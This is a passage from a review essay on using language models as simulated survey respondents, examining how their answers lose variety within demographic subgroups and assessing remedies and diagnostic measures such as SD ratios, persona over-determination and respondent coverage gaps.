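The distributions became much more similar to the human ones, and the ranking of products improved as well. Maier and colleagues had also tried a simpler fix, which kept the direct question and used the prompt to push the models towards the top of the scale. It improved the distributions slightly but made the ranking worse.

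It is less clear how much of the improvement was in spread. When asked for a number, both models mostly answered 3, whereas most real consumers answered 4 or 5, so much of the low similarity came from an error in the average. A similarity of 0.88 is also compatible with a large loss of variety. Suppose the shares of real people answering 1 to 5 are 4, 8, 18, 35 and 35 percent, and the simulated shares are 0, 0, 18, 59 and 23 percent. The largest cumulative gap is 12 points, so the similarity is 0.88, but the SD is 1.09 for the real answers and 0.64 for the simulated ones, a ratio of 0.58. Maier and colleagues' simulated distributions may well be much better than that, but the similarity score alone isn't enough to establish it.

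A further experiment suggests that the personas were not the source of the spread. Maier and colleagues removed all demographic facts from the prompt, so every simulated consumer of a given product had the same description. Gemini's distribution similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but its correlation attainment fell from 91 percent to 16 percent, or to 50 percent with the most favourable set of reference statements. The distributions looked more realistic but contained much less information about which products people preferred.

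High similarity was also fairly easy to achieve on these surveys, because the real products all had average ratings close to 4. A conventional prediction program, trained on half of the surveys with five demographic facts and three product facts, reached a similarity of 0.80 on the other half. Maier and colleagues, who work at a consultancy and at Colgate-Palmolive, tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the statements might do less well elsewhere. In a single trial with another question, about the product's relevance, Gemini's similarity was 0.81.

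Maier and colleagues checked averages within subgroups, but not standard deviations. The simulated consumers followed the real patterns by age and income fairly well, and those by gender and region less well. They advise caution about subgroup results.

In *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a different product. They surveyed 461 American soft drink buyers about eight brands and had GPT-4o answer as each person's demographic twin. The twins' numerical ratings on a seven-point scale were too positive and varied too little, especially for famous brands like Coca-Cola. Semantic similarity rating gave more varied answers, but they were still too positive and less varied than the buyers' own. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that the method is an improvement but cannot replace real data.

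Their version gives each answer only the rating with the highest similarity, whereas Maier and colleagues keep the whole distribution. In the invented example, the answer would count as a 4, and its SD would drop from 0.93 to 0. This probably explains part of the weaker result, though the topic and the reference statements, which the model wrote itself, also differ. Kaiser and colleagues compared the distributions for famous and lesser-known brands, not for subgroups of people.

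### Asking for the whole distribution

A more direct way to recover what the model contains is to ask it what share of people would give each answer. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) argues against simulating each person separately to estimate how a population's answers divide, because the separate simulations collapse to one default answer. It recommends modelling the distribution directly, then assigning answers from it consistently to the simulated people. The computation required does not grow with the number of people, and the paper found the same improvement in three model families.

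This remedy produces slightly too much spread, and its results for yes/no questions are still partly wrong. The paper also concedes that memorisation contaminates the subgroup results. A model may recall published survey results instead of estimating them, and would then do worse on a new question. A good distribution also doesn't show which person holds which opinion. Estimating an SD doesn't require that information, but much of the appeal of simulated respondents depends on it.

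### Better-chosen facts about each segment

Qin, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation*, compared the SD within subgroups against a human benchmark. They asked 594 Americans to rate climate change on three seven-point scales, one of which ran from unpleasant to pleasant. Two open models, Llama 3.1-70B and Mixtral 8x22B, then answered as personas built from different selections of facts. Two of the selections came from an established questionnaire that sorts Americans into six segments by their views on climate change, from "alarmed" to "dismissive".

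Averaged over the two models, the spread inside subgroups was:

| What the persona contained | SD | SD ratio | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Long theory-based profile (59 facts) | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Short theory-based profile (15 facts) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Answers to 4 segment questions | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 15 facts that a prediction program selected | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
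| Answers to 15 segment questions | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Real respondents | 1.19 | 1 | 0.53 |

With demographics alone, Mixtral's SD was 0.02, so nearly everyone in a subgroup gave the same number. With the 15 segment questions, Llama's SD was 1.10, or 92 percent of the human figure. This is strong evidence that the choice of facts matters a great deal. The number of facts matters less, since 59 restored less variety than 15.

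Qin and colleagues are also among the few researchers who report the CV of simulated subgroups next to a human one, and their results show why the CV is a poor measure of variety on rating scales. With the 15 segment questions, the simulated CV roughly matched the human one (0.54 against 0.53), but the simulated SD was still 17 percent lower. Dividing each SD by its CV gives rough means of 1.8 for the simulated respondents and 2.2 for the real ones, and the lower simulated mean raises the CV enough to hide the shortfall.

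The gain in spread came with losses elsewhere. Qin and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly the answers are associated with the facts in the persona. For the 15 segment questions it was 0.34 among real people, 0.24 for Llama and 0.21 for Mixtral. The simulated answers varied nearly as much as real people's, but they depended too little on the persona's facts. The typical distance between two subgroups was about half the human one (0.10 against 0.19). The facts that the prediction program selected did much better on both measures but restored less of the spread within groups, and no selection was best on every measure.

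The most successful personas also needed the most relevant human data. Someone had to ask real people 15 questions about climate change before the models could answer three more on the same subject. This could be worthwhile for adding questions to an existing survey, but not for simulating a group nobody has interviewed. Qin and colleagues chose these two models partly because their answers were diverse, so other models might do worse.

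### Interview material

An interview can contain doubts and experiences that no list of attributes would include. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* used transcripts of 15- to 25-minute interviews with 19 staff members of American after-school programmes. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted each person's answers to 15 questions about their reasons for exercising. The researchers varied whether the prompt included the transcript and whether it included demographic facts.

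Adding the interview to the prompt raised the variance of GPT's and Claude's answers, while Gemini's variance rose when the prompt contained demographic facts instead. Under every condition, all three chatbots' answers still varied much less than the real staff's. Prompts with interviews also produced more accurate answers, which correlated better with people's real answers, and adding demographic facts to those prompts made little difference.

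Nineteen people are too few to estimate a spread well, let alone to divide into subgroups. With 19 real and 19 simulated respondents, the standard error formula for the log SD ratio would give an interval of roughly 0.41 to 1.03 for a ratio of 0.65. The error went in the same direction across three chatbots and eight conditions, so a real shortfall is likely, but its size is uncertain. Interviewing someone for 20 minutes also costs far more than asking 15 survey questions, so the method makes most sense when the transcripts already exist.

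### Personas that the model writes

Real detail is expensive to collect, so some researchers have the model invent it. *Persona Generators* (2026) takes a context, a list of "axes of diversity" (ways the people should differ) and the number of people wanted. In the first stage, a model writes short descriptions one after another and assigns each person a position on the axes. It has the earlier descriptions as input, so it can give the next person a different position. In the second stage, it expands all the descriptions into full personas in parallel, which saves time.

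The order of the stages addresses a real weakness. When a model invents 100 people in 100 separate requests, each request contains no information about the others, so the model may produce the same typical person repeatedly. But none of the three inputs is human survey data, so the procedure can fill the whole range of an axis even if nearly all real people are at one end, which would make the simulated subgroup too varied. Varied personas also don't guarantee varied answers, as the digital twins built from real people's 500 answers show.

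*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) tested about a million personas with six models and found a more serious problem, which is that the simulated opinions became more skewed as the model wrote more of the persona's detail. The bias also appeared in a simulation of the 2024 American presidential election. The paper measured agreement with human opinion, not the SD, so it doesn't show whether invented detail narrowed the spread. But the detail clearly made the overall picture of opinion less accurate, and a wider spread would not make up for a wrong average.

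Reweighting, which gives some personas more influence so that the sample matches the population, didn't help in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). The paper used recent open models and read the probability of every possible answer instead of sampling a single answer. With demographic personas, reweighting slightly increased the distance between simulated and human answers by party, from 0.098 to 0.103 for a Qwen model and from 0.257 to 0.272 for a Gemma model. Reweighting only changes the share of each kind of person in the sample, so it can't correct how people of one kind answer.

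### Higher temperature

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy to try. The model raises the probability of each possible word to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives answer 4 a probability of 95 percent, answer 3 4 percent and answer 5 1 percent. At a temperature of 1, the SD is 0.22. At 2, the probabilities become about 76, 16 and 8 percent, and the SD more than doubles to 0.48, which is still far below the SD of about 1.2 that is common on a five-point scale.

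*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. It used GPT-3.5 to simulate two rounds of the Bank of England's survey of British households' views on inflation, from around the peak of inflation in late 2022. After some temperature tuning, the model matched the overall distributions of answers "quite well". That comparison covers only the whole sample, not its subgroups. Tuning also requires a human distribution to match, and a temperature that suits one question may not suit the next.

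Most other tests found too small an effect:

- Maier and colleagues saw little difference between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5.
- The spread stayed narrow in Tsai and Lai's experiments, and diversity did not change significantly in most of Bhattacharyya and colleagues' models.
- In the interview study, going from 0 to 0.5 raised the variance for all three chatbots but left it well below the human level. In preliminary tests, settings above 0.5 had already produced rambling output that the researchers could not use as survey answers.

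The added variety is also pure run-to-run variation, so the differences between one persona and another stay roughly as they were.

### Training a model to be less uniform

If prompts are not enough, a researcher can change the model. *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026) describes an attempt by Dalloul and Pfeifer in their working paper, *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*. They studied inflation expectations, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys regularly. For 2020, a Llama 3 model matched the human median to within a percentage point. But 95 percent of its simulated households gave answers within a two-point range, while real answers ran from about −25 to +27 percent.

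Varied personas based on the census did not widen the range of answers, and neither did instructions to ignore recent events or to avoid looking up statistics. Dalloul and Pfeifer suspected that the models were repeating official figures from their training data, so they tried two "unlearning" methods to remove those figures from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The first, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make chosen texts less probable, in this case the monthly inflation figures and the published averages of two household surveys. They also kept training the model on individual survey data so that it would not lose its general abilities. The other method, negative preference optimisation, treats the official figures as undesirable answers and pushes the model away from them more gently.

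| | Exactly the most common answer | More than 3 points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 0% |
| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After negative preference optimisation | 37% | 43% |

Among the real households, 44 percent were more than 3 points away, which both methods matched almost exactly. Their full distributions were still more concentrated than the human one and leaned towards higher inflation.

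Dalloul and Pfeifer then repeated a published experiment with 30,000 personas and compared SDs within demographic subgroups, such as education and income groups. The gradient-ascent model recovered most of the human spread. Negative preference optimisation had matched it on the earlier test but failed this one, so a model that looks varied enough on one task needs to be tested again on the next.

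The gradient ascent model got the differences between subgroups wrong. It predicted the highest inflation expectations for people with a college education and for those with the highest incomes, unlike the pattern among real respondents. But it was the only one of the three models whose simulated people reacted differently to different economic news. In its largest set of simulated people, which made up 80 percent of the sample, information about monetary policy lowered expectations by roughly as much as it did for real respondents.

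Forgetting the official figures may not have caused the improvement, because the model also trained on individual survey data that could have taught it how widely answers vary. Training on human answers does not reliably restore the spread either, since the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on social science experiments still lost about half of the human spread. Unlearning also suits questions with a well-known official answer, and there is none for how warmly people feel towards immigrants.

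The table sets out what each remedy achieved and whether researchers checked the spread inside subgroups of people:

| Remedy | Measured change in spread | Remaining gap | Spread checked inside subgroups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity rating, whole distribution (Maier and colleagues) | Distribution similarity from 0.26 to 0.88 (GPT-4o) and from 0.39 to 0.80 (Gemini) | Unclear, because similarity mixes errors in average and spread | No |
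| Semantic similarity rating, best match only (Kaiser and colleagues) | More varied than direct ratings | Less varied than real people | No |
| Asking for the whole distribution (*Distribution-First Population Simulation*) | No collapse to one answer | Slightly too much spread; yes/no questions partly wrong | Memorisation contaminates subgroup results |
| Answers to 15 segment questions (Qin and colleagues) | SD ratio from 0.20 to 0.83, compared with demographics alone | 17% of the SD | Yes |
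| Interview transcripts (*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*) | Higher variance for GPT and Claude | Variance well below human | No, only 19 people |
| Two-stage persona generation (*Persona Generators*) | Personas spread along chosen axes by design | Depends on how well the axes fit the real population | No human data among the inputs |
| Model-written detail (*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*) | More skewed opinions; effect on SD unknown | Unknown | No |
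| Higher temperature (several studies) | Good overall match in one British survey, little change in most other tests | Usually large | Rarely |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent (Towards Data Science) | Share of answers over 3 points from the most common one, from 0% to 43% | Human share 44%, but the full distribution is still too narrow | Yes, most of the SD recovered |
| Unlearning by negative preference optimisation (Towards Data Science) | The same share, from 0% to 43% | Failed to restore the SD in a second test | Yes |

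## The case that a matching spread does not prove real diversity

A higher temperature or a better-chosen persona can bring a simulated subgroup's SD closer to the human one. Some researchers doubt that this is enough. They agree that a low SD ratio is a sign of lost variety, but they consider a ratio of 1 only the first test a silicon sample must pass. Simulated people can disagree with one another as much as real people do, yet hold different opinions from real people or combine opinions in ways that hardly anyone does.

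### Two groups with the same mean and SD

Suppose two groups answer the same five-point question like this:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| SD | 1 | 1 |

Everyone in group A is one point from the mean, so the average squared distance is 1. In group B, a quarter of the people are two points from the mean and the rest are at the mean, so the average squared distance is also 0.25 × 4 = 1.

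Group A has two moderate camps with nobody in between. Most of group B is neutral, with a few strong supporters and opponents. If A were the real subgroup and B its simulation, the SD ratio and the CV ratio would both be 1. The relative variability index would be 0.5 for both groups, and the effective number of answers would be nearly the same (2.0 and 2.1). The Brown-Forsythe test would detect a difference in a large sample, because it uses absolute distances from the median, which average 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. But a bar chart of the answers is the easiest way to see the problem.

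Real simulations often get the shape wrong too. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee split the distance between human and simulated distributions into parts due to differences in mean, spread and shape. Shape accounted for 31 to 40 percent of the squared distance in three of their four data sets. In the fourth, GPT-3's answers had nearly the same spread as the human answers but still made less use of the available options.

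### Noise that brings the SD ratio to 1

If a subgroup has a human SD of 1.20 and a simulated SD of 0.78, the SD ratio is 0.65. Because variances of independent quantities add up, an analyst can raise the ratio to 1 by adding random numbers with a variance of 1.20² − 0.78² = 0.83 to the simulated answers (ignoring the ends of the scale). The added spread is random, so it tells the analyst nothing about what people think.

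The noise also makes the simulation worse at distinguishing between people. If each simulated answer is paired with a human answer, noise raises the simulated SD but leaves the covariance between the two lists unchanged, so the correlation is multiplied by the old SD ratio. For example, a correlation of 0.28 would fall to 0.28 × 0.65 = 0.18.

An even simpler method would ignore the personas and give each simulated person an answer drawn at random from the subgroup's real answers. The mean, SD, CV and shape of the distribution would all match, apart from sampling error. But the simulation would not show which members hold which opinion, or how their opinions on different questions correlate.

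### Over-determination by the persona

A silicon sample can also reach a plausible SD by exaggerating the effect of the persona. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination: the persona determines the simulated answer far more strongly than it determines the real person's answer. Across the 15 questions in their European study, with the human variance set to 1, the averages were:

| | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
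|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the persona predicts | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Persona's share of the source's own variance | 19.2% | 69.5% | 73.1% |

GPT-5-mini's answers vary less than Gemini's, but the persona accounts for a slightly larger share of their variation. Over-determination and a narrow overall spread are therefore separate problems, and a model can have one without much of the other.

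Converted into SD ratios, for everyone and for people with the same profile, these averages and the figures for four of the questions are:

| Question | Gemini, everyone | Gemini, same profile | GPT-5-mini, everyone | GPT-5-mini, same profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | 1.35 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Children should learn obedience | 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0.60 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
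| Interest in politics | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| All 15, from average variances | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Gemini's answers on life satisfaction would pass almost any check of the whole sample. Their SD was 95 percent of the human SD, and their mean was only 0.09 human SDs too low. But the spread among simulated people with the same profile was 70 percent smaller than among real people with the same profile. Gemini's overall spread was wider than the human spread on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's was wider on two, but both models had too little spread within profiles on all 15.

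Noise in the human answers makes people look less predictable than they are, so it could explain part of the gap. Suchecki and Florès calculated that, on a typical question, more than three-quarters of the human variance would have to be noise to explain the whole gap. However, they wrote every prompt in English and always put the personal values just before the question, which may have given those values extra weight. Florès also founded a company that offers synthetic samples.

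### Predicting a person and sampling from a group

Suchecki and Florès also compared each simulated answer with the corresponding real person's answer. The average correlation was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression trained on human answers reached 0.44 using the same 31 attributes.

Those correlations look poor, but a perfect silicon sample would do worse. Suppose that each simulated answer came from another real person with exactly the same profile. The two people would share only the part of the answer that the profile predicts, so their answers would correlate at just 0.19. The table compares the two models with three ideal cases, calculated on the assumption that the profile predicts 19.2 percent of human variance:

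| Source of the simulated answer | SD ratio, everyone | SD ratio, same profile | Correlation with the matched person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real person with the same profile | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Any real person at random | 1 | 1.11 | 0 |
| The best guess from the profile | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gemini | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The best guess for each profile has the highest correlation with people's real answers because it leaves out variation the profile cannot predict. For the same reason, it gives everyone with the same profile the same answer. Making the spread realistic therefore makes predictions of individuals less accurate, unless the persona contains more relevant information. An overall SD ratio of 1 can come from a perfect sample or from answers that ignore the person entirely.

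The two models' answers fall between a sample and a best guess, but the guesses are also partly wrong. The models' answers correlate at 0.59 and 0.55 with the answer the regression predicts for each profile. The models often rely too much on the attribute closest in meaning to the question. For example, when people rated their personal responsibility for climate change, how much they cared about nature accounted for 25 percent of the predictable variation in their ratings, compared with 62 percent in GPT-5-mini's.

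### Opinions that move together

A simulation can match the SD on every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of a group answers 2 and half answers 4 on each of two questions. If the answers are unrelated, a quarter of the people fall into each of the four combinations. A simulation could instead put half of its people at 2 on both questions and half at 4 on both. Each question would have exactly the right distribution, but the simulation would leave out everyone who answered 2 on one question and 4 on the other, which is half of the real group.

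Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. For k questions it can be written as:

D = k / (1 + (k − 1)m)

Here m is the average squared correlation between two different questions. D ranges from 1, when the answers to all 15 questions move together, to 15, when they are unrelated. D was 9.67 for the real respondents, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. By the formula, the typical correlation between two questions was about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. A simulated person's answer to one question therefore predicts their other answers much better than a real person's does.

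Noise weakens correlations and so raises the number of dimensions, though Suchecki and Florès treat it as a separate issue. If 70 percent of the variance on each human question is stable, removing the noise lowers the human figure to about 7.1. GPT-5-mini's answers also vary by chance, with 82.5 percent of their variance stable across repeated draws, and the same correction lowers its figure to about 4.1. Before and after the correction, the model's answers have somewhat less than 60 percent as many dimensions as the human answers.

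### Repeated draws and missing facts

GPT-5-mini's run-to-run variance averaged 12 percent of the variance among real people with similar profiles, ranging from 4.5 percent for life satisfaction to 31.5 percent for loyalty towards leaders. It was also about two-thirds as large as the variance in the model's answers that the persona did not explain. So most of the little variety among simulated people with the same profile seems to be chance.

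Suchecki and Florès then tested what happens when a persona contains less information. For each question, they found the three attributes that contributed most to GPT-5-mini's predictable variation. In 1,000 personas, they either deleted the lines for those attributes or replaced the values with "not recorded".

Hiding facts about real people does not change the people. The variance those facts explained moves into the unexplained part, and the total stays the same. The model's answers behaved differently:

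| | Full persona | Three lines deleted | Three values "not recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the persona predicts | 0.427 | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| Remaining variance | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Total variance | 0.613 | 0.428 | 0.420 |
| Share choosing the most common answer | 45.1% | 55.0% | 54.8% |

Deleting the lines removed 0.197 of predictable variance, but the rest of the variance grew by only 0.012. A persona with less information describes a broader group of people, so answers should vary more among the people who share it. The model's answers barely varied more, and their spread across all personas shrank.

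After the deletion, 53 percent of the answers were different, compared with about 30 percent when the researchers asked again without deleting anything. The attributes still in the prompt also gained influence, explaining 0.230 of the variance in the answers, up from 0.184 with the full personas. In an earlier version of the experiment that hid only the most important attribute, the second-ranked attribute became the most important on 13 of the 15 questions.

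The results behind these averages differ widely by question. The total variance for life satisfaction fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, while the part predicted by the persona grew on three questions. The researchers ran this test only on GPT-5-mini.

### The respondent coverage gap

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole people instead of single answers. They treated a person's answers to 100 questions as one point and measured how far apart two people are by averaging the differences between their answers. For each real person, they found the most similar simulated person. They then calculated:

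respondent coverage gap = d(real to simulated) / d(real to real)

The measure divides the 95th percentile of the distances from real people to their nearest simulated person by the 95th percentile of the distances from real people to their nearest real neighbour. Using the 95th percentile focuses the measure on the people the simulation represents worst, while keeping a single outlier from determining the result. A value of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as a fresh human sample would, and Kumagae and Kaneko got 1.00 when they used such a sample.

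They tested six models on the American part of the World Values Survey and on the 2024 ANES election survey. They formed hundreds of groups of people who shared up to eight attributes, and compared 100 real people with 100 simulated ones at a time. Each prompt included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers, so the answers could depend on one another.

They also built three statistical baselines. One draws each answer independently from the real answers in the group, another adds the correlations between pairs of questions, and the last mixes two types of respondent. The results were:

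| | World Values Survey | ANES | World Values Survey, corrected | ANES, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 | – | – |
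| With pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 | – | – |
| Two types of respondent | 1.11 | 1.14 | – | – |

All three baselines beat all six models. The comparison favours the baselines, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people but did not fit the models to those people. The corrected columns are fairer, because the researchers adjusted each model's answers so that every question had the human distribution, and therefore very nearly the human SD. The models then did better than the independent-answers baseline but worse than the other two, and their gaps stayed well above 1.

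The independent answers match the human distribution on every question by design. Their gap is still 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, because they combine opinions that real people rarely hold together.

Kumagae and Kaneko also reversed the measure, calculating the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one. On both surveys, Llama's simulated people were unusually close to some real people, while other real people had no close simulated match. This suggests that Llama's simulated people cluster around typical profiles. On the ANES, GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen and gpt-oss also produced people unlike any in the human sample.

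Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 moved the gap by at most 0.033. Larger samples helped slowly, and the three open models tested were still between 1.09 and 1.13 with 10,000 simulated people per group instead of 100. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better than the independent answers on the ANES, but no model under any setting beat the baseline with pairwise correlations. Most of the models are small, so the gap may be narrower for the strongest ones, and it may differ in other countries because both surveys are American.

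### Predicting individuals

Some uses of digital twins require predicting what a particular person would say. Ahn, Mao and Lee tested such predictions on four data sets with more than 400,000 people. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the human and the simulated answers. If the average is 3.4, someone who answered 5 has a deviation of +1.6. They squared the correlation between the human and simulated deviations, which gives the share of individual variation that the simulation captures.

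An earlier version of the paper reported 3.05 percent for GPT-4.1's digital twins, against a ceiling of 53.6 percent set by how consistently people answer the same questions twice. The current version scores the best of the released prompts and revises the ceiling, giving 4.44 percent against 61.2 percent. Even a person's own earlier answer would not reach that ceiling, because it contains noise too. It explains about 0.612² = 37 percent of the variation, which is a more realistic target and still far above the models:

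| Data set and model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins in new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Digital twins on the original survey, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES attitudes, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and is comparable only within a row. The average-answer column shows the result of predicting each person's answer as the mean of other people's answers to the question. These predictions have an SD of 0, yet they are more accurate than the model's in every row, so high accuracy is possible even with a complete loss of variety. A researcher simulating a new survey could not use this method, because it requires human answers to the question.

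*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises a similar result from Peng and colleagues' digital twins. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' accuracy was 0.748 with the full persona, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models predicted people's personality scores, often with low average errors. But many predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

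The twins contain some information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues randomly swapped them among the participants in each study 10,000 times. The best random match captured only 0.028 percent of individual variation, compared with 3.05 percent for the correct match. Swapping keeps every simulated answer in the data, so the SD and the shape of the distribution stay the same even though nearly all of the information about individuals is lost.

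Training a model on human answers can also widen the spread of its answers while making them less informative. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their participants' survey answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* reports that this raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the share of individual variation captured fell from 4.44 to 2.31 percent, and the average error in the question means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who checked only the SD ratio would conclude that fine-tuning had greatly improved the model.

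### Checks that need no human data

All these comparisons require a human benchmark, which a researcher studying a new question may not have. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) developed checks that need little or no human data. They asked nine models to rate, from 1 to 6, how much various claims could harm specific groups. The models answered as men, as women and as an average person.

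One check is whether the average person's rating lies between the men's and the women's. If men average 2 and women average 4, a population made up of men and women cannot average 5. Neumann and colleagues tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. The condition held for at least 80 percent of the claims in only 12 combinations, and for at least 90 percent in only two. A stricter check requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average on every claim about a topic. Only 19 of the 96 combinations were compatible with any such mix. These checks are hard to pass when the simulated men and women give nearly the same rating, because the average has little room to fall between them.

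Another check is whether a model's answers show the differences that a researcher already expects. Men and women should agree on claims such as "A circle is round" and differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations.

Neumann and colleagues checked averages but note that researchers can adapt the approach to the spread. The law of total variance is one such test. If simulated men and women have means of 2 and 4 and an SD of 0.5 each, an equal mix of them must have a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, or an SD of 1.12. An SD of 0.5 for the "general public" would contradict the model's own answers about men and women. The masking test works without human data as well, since a population's total spread should not depend on how many facts about its members are in the prompt. A simulation can pass and still get every group's opinions wrong, because these tests check only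 its consistency.

### Uses that need only a distribution

Defenders of silicon samples can reply that most surveys are not about individuals. A polling firm wants to know how many voters support a policy and doesn't need to identify them. Ahn and colleagues accept that the right test depends on the use: estimating an average requires accurate averages, studying disagreement requires accurate distributions, and only replacing a specific person requires individual accuracy. Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for exploring ideas, pretesting questionnaires and comparing broad segments, but not for studying differences within a segment.

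The reply is right about individual prediction. Even a perfect sample of Europeans would correlate at only 0.19 with the matched respondents, so a low correlation is no reason to reject a sample meant to reproduce a distribution. But the reply does not rebut the evidence about spread among people with the same profile, because that spread is part of the subgroup's distribution.

Many questions about distributions also depend on combinations of answers. In the two-question example, suppose an answer of 4 means liking a product. Half of the real people like each product, and a quarter like both. In the simulation, half like both, so a company planning to sell the two together would expect twice as many customers as it would get. *Synthetic Personalities* adds that when a company builds a segment out of twins, errors in the individual twins carry over to the whole segment.

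The reply also holds only if a distribution that matches on old questions will match on new ones, which are the only questions worth simulating. For individual prediction, at least, performance was much worse on new experiments. A model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments captured 7.57 percent of individual variation in those experiments but only 0.73 percent in 40 new ones.

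## Why models give the typical answer for a group

Researchers have offered four explanations for why simulated members of a subgroup give uniform answers. Training may reward the most likely answer, which is the same for everyone with a given profile. The later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a chatbot, may remove variety. The training text may under-represent some opinions. And personas may leave out most of what makes people differ. All four explanations could be true at once, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed.

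### Predicting the likeliest answer

Statisticians face the same problem when they fill in missing survey answers. Suppose 100 people answer a question with a mean of 3 and an SD of 1.2, and another 100 skip it. The best single guess for each missing answer is 3, but filling every gap with a 3 lowers the SD of the completed data to 0.85. Guessing from each person's age and education recovers the variance between people who differ in those traits, but people of the same age and education still all get the same answer.

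Ziaei (2026) estimated in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* that the best single guesses from personas of about 60 words would have only about 31 percent of the human SD. The personas described real respondents to the World Values Survey by age, gender, country, religion, trust and broad values.

Statisticians repair the damage by adding a random error to each guess, or by copying the answer of a similar person. A language model could do something equivalent by sampling from a range of answers. The "accuracy-optimization hypothesis" of Li and colleagues gives a reason why it might not. If a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and the model gives that answer with probability qᵢ, the expected share of matches is:

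U = Σ pᵢqᵢ

A model matches the most people in a group when it always gives the most common answer. If the group splits 60–40, this matches 60 percent of people, while giving the two answers in a 60–40 ratio matches only 52 percent on average.

The proof is correct, but the first stage of training uses a different score. It rewards the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. For the same 60–40 group, the two scores favour opposite strategies:

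| Probability given to the majority answer | Expected share of matches | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | −0.67 |
| 80% | 56% | −0.78 |
| 100% | 60% | minus infinity |

A model that fully succeeded at the first stage would reproduce the 60–40 split. Li and colleagues attribute the uniform answers to next-word prediction itself, but that doesn't follow from their proof. Something else has to push the model towards the most common answer. Setting the temperature to 0 would do so, however varied the model's probabilities are.

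*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that training on likelihood rewards mainstream expressions and suppresses marginal ones, so that models act as an "average persona". In one example, players of a game each try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people did (33, 50 and 66) but chose the numbers in between far less often. The paper describes the problem well but supports its explanation with citations rather than a test. The same objection applies to this explanation, because the log score also penalises a model for giving rare expressions too little probability.

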